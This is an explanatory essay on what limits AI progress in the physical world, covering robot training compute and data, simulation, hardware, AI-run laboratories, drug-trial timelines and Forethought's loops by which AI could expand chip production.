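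Normal Tech's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* doubts that the paradox is real. Nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks, and AI researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so human and computer difficulty will naturally seem opposed. The essay also warns against using the paradox to predict slow progress in robotics. Computer vision was a standard example of a skill that was hard for machines until deep learning greatly improved object recognition in 2012 and 2013.

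Erdil predicted in December 2024 that AI would automate the abstract parts of mathematics and research before plumbing, car repair or surgery. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 fit this forecast well. They also fit Normal Tech's suggestion that AI improves fastest where it can check its answers, so these results don't show which explanation is right.

### Whether more compute would help

Epoch AI collected 26 manipulation models, which control robots that handle objects, and compared the largest with frontier models in other fields. In August 2025, the trend line for the largest manipulation models was at about 1% of the training compute of frontier models.

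This figure includes more than robot-specific training, because Epoch counted all the compute behind any parameters that affect a robot's actions, including the earlier training of a language model inside the robot model. Among the models for which Epoch could separate the robot-specific part, the largest such effort took about 10^23 FLOP, one 5,000th of what xAI used for Grok 4. Some well-known models were also far below the trend line. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, for example, used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP in total, one 8,000th of Grok 4's compute. However, Epoch left out the compute that companies used for simulations and synthetic data, and it could not estimate many models, including Google's Gemini Robotics.

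Many of the strongest manipulation models come from labs that train much larger models for other purposes. Epoch infers that these labs could use more compute on robots but would gain little from it under current conditions. As with other uses of the idle-inputs test described earlier, this inference could be wrong, since a lab may keep its chips for chatbots simply because chatbots earn more. Epoch also names scarce data as a key constraint, but it relies on experts' opinions for this because it can't tell from the compute figures which other input is missing.

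Newer figures are mixed. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, October 2026) describes a family of robot models trained at Meta with at most 9.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is still tiny. But Epoch's counting rule includes all the training compute of the general-purpose language models that lead Playground's robot-control ranking. By that rule, frontier-scale compute has reached robots, yet most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. This is stronger evidence that compute alone is not enough than the 1% figure is.

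Compute can also limit robots while they are operating. The largest RoboJEPA model has 8 billion parameters and needs several seconds to plan a few steps, even on a cluster of chips. A robot has only a fraction of a second to catch a slipping plate, so a larger model may choose better actions but respond too late.

If enough data becomes available, progress could be sudden. Training compute for manipulation models followed a trend of about 4.5-fold growth a year between 2018 and 2025, so a 100-fold increase would take about three years at that rate. But a lab that already owns the chips could make that increase in a single training run.

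### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated the size of the data shortage in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025). As van der Hoeven explains in *Humanoid robots are advancing but face a massive data gap*, a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text behind a large language model. Reading non-stop at 250 words a minute, the person would get through about 13 trillion words, which is roughly right for recent models. If robots need one hour of data for every hour of that reading, they need

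100,000 years × 365 days × 24 hours = 876 million hours.

A thousand robots working 20 hours a day would produce 7.3 million hours of data a year, so they would take 120 years to produce about 880 million hours. A hundred thousand robots would take 1.2 years.

The largest collections are still far from this. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) lists the sizes of many datasets, and Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* gives the amount of data used for the company's first large model. Its successor, GEN-1, used over half a million hours of data by April 2026, according to RoboHorizon's *Generalist's GEN-1 Brain Hits 99% Success, 3x Speed* (2026).

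| Data | Type | Hours | Share of 876 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot World | Teleoperated robots | 2,976 | 0.0003% |
| Physical Intelligence's π0 | Mostly its own robots | Over 10,000 | 0.001% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Hand-held grippers | Over 100,000 | 0.01% |
| GEN-0 | Manipulation in homes and workplaces | 270,000 | 0.03% |
| GEN-1 | Physical interaction | Over 500,000 | 0.06% |
| HumanNet | Video of people | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

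Generalist AI's data nearly doubled in five months. If it kept growing at that rate, it would reach 876 million hours in about five years, though two data points are a poor basis for a forecast.

Money could also close much of the gap. At an illustrative wage of $20 an hour, operators would cost $17.5 billion. Ma and colleagues put the cost of a low-cost teleoperation station at about $20,000, so 100,000 stations would add $2 billion. The total of $19.5 billion is more than the nearly $12 billion investors have put into humanoid robots this year, but Anthropic now spends about as much on compute in six months. Hiring would be harder than raising the money, because keeping 100,000 stations busy for 20 hours a day takes 250,000 people on eight-hour shifts.

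The conversion from text to robot time is very rough, since an hour of reading and an hour of movement may not teach a model equally much. Robots may need fewer hours, because they can start from models that already understand images and instructions. The total of 876 million hours also equals the waking experience of about 55,000 four-year-olds, so the gap is mostly due to current learning methods. But robots could need more hours if the data is repetitive. A hundred thousand robots sorting the same parcels would reach the total in 1.2 years without learning other tasks, such as cooking.

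### What more data buys

Robot scaling laws give a better idea of how much data robots need. Generalist AI found that after further training on a given set of tasks, a model's error in predicting the next action falls along a power law as the pretraining dataset grows. *Training power laws translate to robotics* reports that this held only for models with at least about 7 billion parameters. Smaller models stopped absorbing new data, so using more data can require more compute. More data still reduces the error on Generalist AI's own curve, so its announcement that robotics is "no longer limited by data" makes more sense as a claim that the company can now get the data it needs.

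Xiaomi measured task success as well as prediction error. It pretrained versions of a 5.1-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data, gave each version the same post-training, and tested them on four tidying and packing tasks in places that were new to the model.

| Hours of pretraining data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 2,500 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 20,000 | 75% |

Between 2,500 and 20,000 hours, each doubling of the data removed about 19% of the remaining failures. If that rate held, the model would need about 400,000 hours to reach 90% success and 800 million hours to reach 99%. The 800 million figure is an extrapolation 40,000-fold beyond the experiment, and it is close to Goldberg's only by coincidence. Still, the curve suggests that adding general data is a very inefficient way to make a robot reliable.

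Xiaomi concluded that data was the main bottleneck because data affected prediction error more than model size did. With 5,000 hours of data or less, the error began to rise again during training, a sign that the model was memorising its examples. The results from trials on real robots are less clear. Doubling the model from 2.6 to 5.1 billion parameters raised success from 61% to 75%, more than the last doubling of data did, and doubling the model again added four points. Compute also limited Xiaomi's research, since its budget restricted these experiments to 20,000 of its 100,000 hours of data.

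#### Where extra compute stops helping

Unlike these models, RoboJEPA is a world model, which predicts how the scene will change if the robot makes a certain movement. The robot receives a picture of the finished task, uses the model to test many sequences of movements, and starts on the one whose predicted result looks most like the picture.

Zholus and colleagues trained versions with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on 23 public datasets from 12 types of robot, with 6,692 hours of recorded actions. They fitted a curve to the smaller versions and used it to predict the errors of the two largest:

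L = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

As in the scaling law for text, L is the error, C is training compute and E is the floor. The other letters are fitted constants. Because the exponent changes with compute, this curve can level off faster than an ordinary power law, and it predicted the large models' error two to three times more accurately. For scenes from a real robot, raising compute from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP lowers the error from about 0.23 to 0.22, and the floor is 0.218. Zholus and colleagues conclude that the model is close to saturation with its current data and training.

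Compute mattered a great deal before that point. In simulation, models began to move an arm to a target at around 10^20 FLOP, got round an obstacle at around 10^21, and pushed an object towards a target only at around 10^22. Training the model to predict further ahead lowered the floor, so the data alone doesn't set it. On a real arm, the largest version grasped objects in 67% of attempts but picked them up and placed them correctly in only 27%.

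RoboJEPA's prediction error was a good guide to how well the robot performed. *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that error in imitating an expert's movements is not always a reliable guide to success. Generalist AI's scaling law uses this kind of imitation error, so it is weaker evidence about what the company's robots can do.

#### The price of precision

Xu and colleagues studied how much data a robot needs to become more precise. In one simulated task, an arm had to push a square peg into a hole, and they varied the gap between the two. To reach a given success rate, the number of demonstrations N rose with the required precision P according to

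log N = m/(P − c) + n

where P is the gap in millimetres and c is the smallest gap the system can manage with any amount of data. For 50% success at this task, c is 2.35, m is 8.59 and n is 7.62, with logarithms to base 2.

| Gap around the peg | Demonstrations for 50% success |
|---|---|
| 10 mm | 430 |
| 6 mm | 1,000 |
| 5 mm | 1,900 |
| 4 mm | 7,300 |
| 3 mm | 1.9 million |

The last two rows are extrapolations, because training runs typically used between 200 and 2,000 demonstrations, and the last gap is narrower than any in the experiment. The limit c changed when Xu and colleagues altered the system. Without a camera on the robot's wrist, it rose to 3.85 mm, so no number of demonstrations would have been enough for a 3 mm gap. Cleaner demonstrations lowered it to 1.27 mm. A scripted expert produced these by pushing the peg straight in. It failed about half the time at 5 mm, but Xu and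 colleagues kept only its successes. A more careful expert succeeded 98% of the time, but its repeated small corrections were harder to imitate.

The experiments covered only imitation in simulation, and the pattern might not hold for robots that learn by practice. Still, the results suggest that a factory that needs another millimetre of precision should consider a better camera before paying for a million demonstrations.

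### Substitutes for robot data

Recording people costs much less than recording robots. Ma and colleagues tested whether video filmed from a person's own viewpoint can replace robot data in pretraining. They estimated hand positions in each video and converted them into robot gripper movements. They then pretrained the same model on either 5,000 hours of this video or 5,000 hours of robot data, and trained both versions further on 1,500 demonstrations on the target robot.

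The two versions predicted the robot's movements about equally well on tasks from the second stage. On 25 new tasks, the version pretrained on human video had about 20% less error. More robot data hardly helped with the new tasks, while more human video kept reducing the error.

The greater variety of the human video probably explains much of this. The robot data came from a limited range of laboratory setups, and teleoperation is slow. A hundred hours of robot data contained about 8,000 separate action sequences, compared with 45,000 in a hundred hours of human video. Matching the datasets by hours therefore favored the video, but the comparison is fair for a company that pays for data by the hour.

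Ma and colleagues also ran tests on real robots. The model pretrained on human video succeeded 92.5% of the time with familiar objects and 90% with unfamiliar ones, while a model without this pretraining succeeded 40% and 0% of the time. This shows that human video is useful, but the tests did not compare it with robot data.

Hand-held grippers are a compromise between collecting data with robots and filming people. A person carries a gripper like the robot's, with a camera attached, through ordinary homes and shops. This requires no robot, and the recording includes the gripper's movements, so researchers don't have to guess them from video. Xiaomi's results show that a model can learn a lot this way, although Xiaomi's model still needed 10,000 hours of post-training data, mostly from robots.

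Sergey Levine, a roboticist at Physical Intelligence, argues in *Sporks of AGI* that human video, hand-held grippers and simulation can supplement real robot data but not replace it. A model benefits from substitute data only where that data resembles real robot data. As models improve, they get better at telling the two apart, so the useful overlap shrinks. Developers can hide the differences, but this also hides information the model could have used. One reader replied that tennis players learn mostly from drills, so the important question is how much real data a robot needs.

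The evidence so far fits Levine's main point, since both Xiaomi and Ma's team finished training with robot data. It gives less support to the idea that better models gain less from substitutes for robot data. Xiaomi's largest model did best after pretraining on hand-held recordings, though it was still small compared with language models. Levine's company also has a commercial interest in the argument because it has invested in its own fleet of robots.

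#### Simulation

A simulator can run many robots at once, reset itself after every attempt and record exactly what happened. Where it is accurate, a lab can replace time on real robots with compute, so the amount of data it can generate depends on how many chips it has. Simulators are least reliable for friction, soft materials and small movements at the point of contact, which matter most when a robot handles cloth or cables.

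Robots that practice in simulation may still fail to combine what they have learned. On RoboCasa365, a simulated kitchen benchmark, Xiaomi's model completed 80% of the simple tasks but only 32% of the longer tasks it had not seen in training. Both sets of tasks used the same simulated robot body and physics, so inaccurate physics can't explain the difference.

#### Robots that learn at work

Robots doing paid work could collect data as a by-product. In an interview with Patel, Levine says that when this cycle of work and data collection starts is more important to watch than when robots are finished. A company can start sooner by giving its robots a narrower job. A thousand robots would produce about 15 times GEN-1's training data in a year.

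However, a robot at work mostly repeats what it can already do. In the podcast Automated, Levine says that robots learn best from tasks just beyond their current ability. A robot that succeeds 96% of the time fails only once in 25 attempts, so it has few failures to learn from. Customers want as few failures as possible, so a company that wants useful data may have to pay for practice separately.

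Goldberg thinks that conventional engineering has to start the cycle. Engineers would program robots with explicit models of geometry and physics, and add learning where it helps, so that the robots are reliable enough for customers to buy. Roboticists disagree about this. The Robot Report contrasts Goldberg's view with that of technology leaders such as Elon Musk, who expect humanoid robots trained on large amounts of data to perform surgery or work as butlers within a few years. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* reports that Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT argued for data-based methods in a debate that Goldberg moderated. The two positions are easier to combine than the debate implies, because a conventionally programmed robot that sorts parcels also records data, although most of that data is about parcels.

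### Hardware and new bodies

A simple way to test a robot's hardware is to let a person control it. If a skilled operator can refill a printer through the robot's cameras and arms but the model can't, the model lacks the skill and the hardware is good enough. If the operator can't do it either, more training is unlikely to help. Every successful teleoperated demonstration shows that the hardware could handle that task at least once. But datasets leave out whatever operators couldn't do, and a demonstration shows little about whether the robot is fast, cheap or durable enough for daily work.

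Touch is the most likely weak point for robots doing fine work. Brooks predicts that today's humanoids will not become dexterous, largely because of it. People rely on thousands of sensors in each hand to control their grip, while video records only what the hand looks like. If Brooks is right, companies are collecting millions of hours of data that lack the information most important for dexterity. Xu's wrist-camera experiment shows that more data can't always make up for a missing sensor, though the experiment concerned sight rather than touch.

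Data from one robot also doesn't fully carry over to another. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 systems or groups of methods to see what developers can reuse on a new robot and what work remains. Plans and the meaning of instructions transfer easily, but movements depend much more on the robot's body. Two robots can respond differently to the same command to move a hand five centimetres, and a hand with three fingers has to grip a cup differently from one with five. Engineers still have to match the model's outputs to the new robot's controls, then get the robot to apply the right force and recover safely from mistakes.

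Domae and colleagues placed none of the 21 in the category where the main remaining work was safety and recovery. They take this as a sign that safety and recovery have been neglected, not solved. Published success rates also leave out how many weeks of adjustment were needed to reach them, so two models with the same score can require very different amounts of adjustment.

More varied training may reduce the work of adapting a model to a new robot body. In simulated walking, training on more kinds of body prepared a model for unfamiliar bodies better than training on more data from the same few. Walking is easier to simulate than handling objects, so this result may not apply to robot hands. A company can also avoid much of the adaptation work by building many copies of one robot, though it then loses access to most data from other designs.

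### Results from 2026

Robots can already be very reliable at tasks they have trained for. Generalist AI reported in April that GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time on average at tasks where earlier models managed 64%, according to The Robot Report. It worked about three times as fast and needed about an hour of robot data for each result. Generalist AI also published videos of robots repeating tasks hundreds of times in a row. But the company chose the tasks, and the results don't show how GEN-1 would cope with a new task in an unfamiliar home. Xiaomi's model, tested in new places without training for them, reached 79% at best, so an hour of practice on the task itself can improve reliability more than thousands of hours of general data.

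Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) reports a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines, where a humanoid robot running DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts with 96% success. Neither data nor hardware prevented the robot from doing this job in a real factory. The result doesn't show that the robot could do other factory jobs, or that it would cost less than a worker or a conventional machine. A 96% success rate may also be too low for a production line. At 60 parts an hour, the robot would fail more than twice an hour, so someone would have to stay nearby.

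General-purpose language models can control a humanoid too, at least in simulation. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested several of them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. A model that was not built for robots can turn general knowledge into useful movement, which suggests that robots may need less data of their own than Goldberg's calculation implies. With only 100 episodes, the true success rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. The test also can't show how Astra would deal with worn joints, slippery objects or a real robot that falls over while the model is still computing its next action.

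## How physical experiments and construction slow progress

Even a robot that could handle any object would have to wait for cells to divide and concrete to set. These delays fall mainly under the access claim, but they also slow learning, because human and AI scientists often need the result of one experiment to choose the next.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists ask how much extra output one more worker or machine would bring. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), suggests asking the same about intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots, and some projects may likewise gain little from more intelligence. Amodei lists five things that can hold a project back however clever the people or machines working on it are:

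- The speed of the outside world. Cells, animals and people take their time, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Missing data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Complexity. Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.
- Human rules and habits, such as the legal requirements for clinical trials.
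- Physical laws. A chip, for instance, can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before it becomes unreliable.

Amodei expects most of these limits, except physical laws, to loosen over time. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or build a bigger particle accelerator.

Amodei guesses that millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. By his account, about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks more talent could make such discoveries ten times as frequent. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters. Some could also have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but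 took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. Many of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so scientists can pursue them at the same time.

The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because it is easy to see in hindsight which bacterial curiosity deserved attention, and nobody counts the ones that led nowhere. Amodei also runs a company that sells AI, but he is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time. One forum commenter on *Machines of Loving Grace* thinks even this is too cautious, and doubts that anyone can be confident that there is no way to speed up or get round most of the bottlenecks.

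### A ten-year drug project

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop. Thinking, such as designing compounds and analysing results, takes three of those years, and tests in cells, animals and patients take the other seven.

| Change | Thinking | Testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 years | 7 years | 10 years |
| Thinking is ten times faster | 0.3 | 7 | 7.3 |
| Tests take half as long | 3 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
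| Both | 0.3 | 3.5 | 3.8 |

Amdahl's law applies here too. Even unlimited thinking speed would shorten the project only from 7.3 years to 7, while halving the testing time would now shorten it by 48%, compared with 35% before thinking sped up.

Some of the seven years is due to bureaucracy rather than biology, and Amodei blames much of the rest on drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and researchers need many patients to tell such a small effect from chance. By a standard rule of thumb, a trial that compares two groups needs about 16/d² patients in each, where d is the drug's average effect divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients differ. If d is 0.2, each group needs about 400 patients, but if d is 0.6, it needs only about 44. AI that designed much more effective drugs would therefore make trials smaller. Regulators approved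 the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks about two months would have been enough.

A strong effect doesn't speed up every part of testing, though. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, however well the drug works. The vaccine trials were quick partly because so many people were catching the virus. A treatment for ageing could take decades to show its benefits unless scientists find an early sign that reliably predicts them.

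The table covers a single drug. With enough laboratories and volunteers, companies could test ten times as many drugs at once, but each would still take 7.3 years. Only one generation of drugs would then fit in Amodei's window of 5 to 10 years, with hardly any time to learn from its failures and try again. He assumes instead that a drug will take about a year from start to finish, which leaves time for several attempts. His forecast therefore depends at least as much on shorter trials as on faster thinking.

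### Laboratories run by AI

Automated laboratories show how much of the delay in an experiment is unavoidable. In the best-documented recent case, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The goal was to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper, which uses a mixture of DNA, chemicals and the contents of broken-up cells to produce a protein without living cells.

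Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how each round worked in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 designed plates of 384 tiny wells, with up to 78 mixtures on each plate and four copies of each. Software rejected any design that the robots couldn't carry out. The robots then mixed the ingredients, left them for about 20 hours and measured how much of a fluorescent protein had formed. GPT-5 analysed the results, wrote notes and designed the next round.

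The system tested 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates in six rounds over six months. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports higher totals of more than 36,000 reactions on 580 plates. The best recipe cut the protein's cost from $698 to $422 a gram.

Six incubations of 20 hours add up to five days, so if all the plates in a round could have incubated together, the chemistry would have taken less than 3% of the six months. Analysis, human work and queues for the machines presumably took most of the rest, and better organisation could shorten all three.

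People still had a lot of work to do. They prepared the ingredients and loaded them into the machines. Early on, identical mixtures gave results that varied by more than 40%, so the staff reformulated several solutions and brought the typical variation down to 17%. They bought ingredients that GPT-5 suggested, although most of the suggested enzymes were not for sale. They also changed the DNA and improved the cell extract. Halfway through, they gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access and the paper that described the previous record. It then took three rounds and two months to beat that record.

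So many things changed at once that it is hard to say how much of the saving came from GPT-5's recipes. Staff also had to retest the best recipes by hand in larger tubes, and the $422 figure comes from those tests. The cheapest recipe made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in the tubes but only 0.29 grams in the tiny wells, probably because the wells let in less oxygen. OpenAI adds that the project covered only one protein and one version of the process.

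An earlier project relied mainly on people rather than robots. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had improved a standard method for copying pieces of DNA in bacteria. The model proposed changes over several rounds, and scientists at Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company, tested them by hand and sent back the data. The final method produced 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of DNA. The bacteria need roughly a night to grow before anyone can count the results, so even a faster model couldn't complete several rounds in a day. A few scientists following instructions were enough for this task, but robots matter more when a project needs thousands of tests.

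### What can replace waiting

Running more tests at once can reduce the number of rounds. Suppose researchers want to find the lowest effective dose of a drug among 1,000 possible doses. Each test takes a week and shows whether a given dose is high enough. One test per round can halve the range of possible answers, while 31 tests spread evenly across the range can divide it by 32.

| Tests per round | Rounds, at one week each | Total tests |
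|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 999 | 1 | 999 |

Shortening a series of experiments from ten weeks to two by running tests in parallel takes about six times as many tests, and shortening it to one week multiplies that number by another 16. A laboratory with cheap robots can therefore save a lot of time, up to a point. Parallel testing also requires researchers to know all the possible answers in advance. They can't test a drug for side effects until they have learned from an earlier experiment which drug to make.

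Better choices of what to test can save both experiments and time. Before reading the paper on the previous record, GPT-5 suggested several ingredients that had made that record possible. An AI that knows the literature well may skip whole rounds of testing this way, although someone still has to check that its suggestions work.

Simulation can also help researchers choose what to test. Suppose five out of 100 possible drugs work, and a simulation passes 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. About four good drugs and nine or ten bad ones will go on to trials. The chance that a tested drug works rises from 5% to 30%, and the average number of trials per success falls from 20 to 3.4. But each trial takes as long as before, and the simulation has rejected one good drug.

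A simulation would have to be about as trustworthy as a clinical trial to replace it. Ginkgo's small wells, a cheap substitute for larger tubes, ran the same chemistry on real ingredients, and their yields could still be wrong by a factor of ten. A simulated patient can be wrong in far more ways. Simulation can save the most waiting where researchers already know the rules well, as they do for airflow over a wing, and the least where they are still working them out.

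### When the experiment is on society

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a stronger case for delay in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts analysis that they reviewed in draft, describes the four stages in their account: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage depends on the one before it, but developers also need feedback from later stages to improve the earlier ones, so progress can go no faster than adoption.

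AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through a feedback loop, since better cars could drive in more places and collect better data, but this took over two decades because every stage needed trials on real roads. Some faults are hard to foresee without such trials. Waymo's driverless taxis, for example, kept honking at one another in the middle of the night after crowding into the same car park. A hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when put into use.

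Experiments on people and institutions can also cause social harm. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly. Their forecast is partly a recommendation, so a government that chose to take more risks could prove it wrong without refuting their reasoning.

The argument combines the learning claim with the access claim, and one has held up better than the other. In a talk at the World Bank, Narayanan said that learning from the internet is over and that AI now has to learn by doing. In mathematics, though, AI has made a lot of progress without waiting for customers.

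In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Cotra and Narayanan debated whether skills learned in fields such as video games will transfer to real work. Cotra suggested that after 10 million practice runs on video games, a model might need only 10,000 examples of real work to become a lawyer, instead of 10 million. Narayanan agreed that this would count strongly against a speed limit. He said the most convincing evidence would be a real-world skill that developers had built mostly in a laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting a good legal complaint after talking to the client. GPT-6.2 Astra's control of a humanoid is a step in that direction, though so far only in simulation.

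They also disagreed about reliability. Narayanan pointed out that agents do better where mistakes do little harm. A poor research summary wastes a few minutes, while a shopping agent can spend its owner's money on the wrong thing. He saw no sign in 2025 that more compute alone would solve the reliability problem. Cotra replied that models may lack only one or two abilities, such as noticing their own errors and learning from few examples. If so, developers who added those abilities might not need years of field data for every product.

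The access part of the argument doesn't depend on how this turns out. In a later guide to their essay, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because AI can't remove an external bottleneck by improving its own design. Their example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the downsides of not modernising it. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

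An average over the whole economy can hide much faster change in some places. Second Thoughts raises the possibility that start-ups and lightly regulated countries will adopt AI first and outcompete everyone else. Cotra worries that AI companies will apply their systems mainly to their own research, which requires no customers and little permission. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves accepted in May 2026 that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company first. *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out that slow change can also be unprecedented. The exception for AI companies matters most for forecasting AI progress, because their research isn't slowed by institutions it doesn't involve, such as hospitals, which may take decades to change how they work.

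### How AI could build its own computing power

However, AI companies need factories to make their chips and power stations to supply their electricity, so the compute limit is partly a limit on construction. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three loops through which AI could speed up its own progress. The first is the software loop discussed earlier. In the second, AI designs better chips, and in the third, AI and robots build more of them.

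| Loop | Work that AI must take over | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI labs | About 3 months to train a model | 50% |
| Chip technology | Research at chip designers, chip makers and their suppliers | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | 65% |
| Chip production | All work in building and running chip factories, including mining and transport | Years to build factories | 80% |

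The percentages are Forethought's rough guesses and ignore obstacles such as regulation and war.

#### Chip design

The chip technology loop needs no robots of its own, because people in existing factories can make the new designs. Its delays vary a lot with the kind of improvement. A factory can often start making a new Nvidia design straight away. But when the Dutch company ASML improves the design of the machines it makes for printing circuits with ultraviolet light, it then has to build the new machines and install them in factories. New materials can take longer still.

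Forethought expects AI to take over this research later than it takes over AI research. Much of the knowledge passes from expert to apprentice at companies that don't share it with AI labs. The tasks are also more varied than in AI research, and researchers have to test many of their ideas on physical hardware.

Forethought argues for acceleration on the grounds that each doubling of hardware research has historically led to about five doublings in computing power per dollar. But that research included experiments and equipment as well as thinking, and AI would at first multiply only the thinking. If thinking accounts for more than a fifth of the effect, doubling it still brings more than one doubling in computing power per dollar, so the feedback loop between AI and hardware accelerates. But if thinking and experiments are complements, thinking's share will shrink as AI supplies more of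 it.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate that today's kind of chip could become about 200 times as energy-efficient. Beyond that, physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. If each calculation erases about ten bits, the best possible conventional chip could do 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule, about three million times as many as today's chips (about 10^13), though nobody knows how to build such a chip.

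#### Chip factories and robots

The chip production loop links the shortage of capable robots to the shortage of compute. Robots would have to mine materials, build factories and run them, and the resulting chips would train better AI to control more robots. If robots can build everything they need, including more robots, twice as many robots can build twice as much. Any improvement in the robots then makes growth accelerate. Because of this argument, Forethought is more confident about the chip production loop, which is the slowest, than about the other loops.

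Growth depends heavily on how long the system takes to copy itself. If robots and factories double every two years, capacity grows 32-fold in a decade, compared with about 1,000-fold if they double every year. Both are slower than today's growth in the computing power of AI chips sold, which at 2.5-fold a year would reach almost 10,000-fold in a decade. But today's growth also relies on better chips and on moving money, factory space and electricity to AI from other uses. Once those sources run low, automated construction could keep compute growing.

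Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI could use about 300,000 times as much energy on Earth. A factor of 100 comes from raising AI's share of electricity, which they put at 0.1% to 0.3%, and a factor of about 3,000 comes from covering far more of the planet with solar panels. AI now uses tens of gigawatts, nearer 1% of the world's electricity, so part of the first factor has already been used up. The second factor is a physical limit, and it is hard to imagine people accepting solar panels on anything close to that scale.

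Forethought considers several sequences of events plausible. Better software alone might increase AI's effective compute a million-fold within months, and the resulting AI might then find much faster ways to build factories. Or software progress might stall after a thousand-fold gain, or never accelerate by itself, and further progress would have to wait for chips and construction. Forethought notes that fruit flies, brains included, can double in number in days, which hints that production could eventually be very fast. But flies find their materials ready-made, while a chip factory needs extremely pure chemicals and some of the most complicated machines ever built.

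Robots could help long before they can do all of this. Assembling a factory from finished parts takes less time than making the machines that make those parts, and some data centre projects are already short of construction workers. Robots that could lay cable and install racks would ease that shortage even if they were useless inside a chip factory. But they wouldn't ease a shortage of turbines until they could also build turbines, and they wouldn't help with a gas pipeline that a regulator has blocked.

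## Turning the constraints into a forecast

A shortage tells a forecaster little about dates until someone estimates how fast it will ease and what will hold progress back afterwards. The work takes five steps:

1. Name the capability precisely enough that people could later agree whether AI has it.
2. List the inputs it needs.
3. Find the scarcest one.
4. Estimate how fast its supply will grow.
5. Ask what will limit progress once there is enough of it, and estimate that input's growth too.

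A forecaster who leaves out the last step will usually give dates that are too early.

### AI research, household robots and new medicines

Suppose the capability is AI that can do everything the researchers at a leading lab do. Building and running it takes research labour, experiment compute, chips to run the AI researchers on, and good training problems. AI labour is growing fastest. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so that growth can't last long, and the number of AI researchers will come to depend on the supply of chips, as experiments already do.

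That makes chips the most likely limit. The computing power of new AI chips has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* suggests that growth may slow because larger projects take longer to plan and build. Epoch's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. On the current trend, a company would own a trillion-dollar cluster of chips in about 2030, but the longer lead times would delay that to about 2035. Money could run short sooner. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a huge commercial success by then. If both chips and money stay plentiful, human attention may be the next limit, since people still steer most code changes at Google DeepMind.

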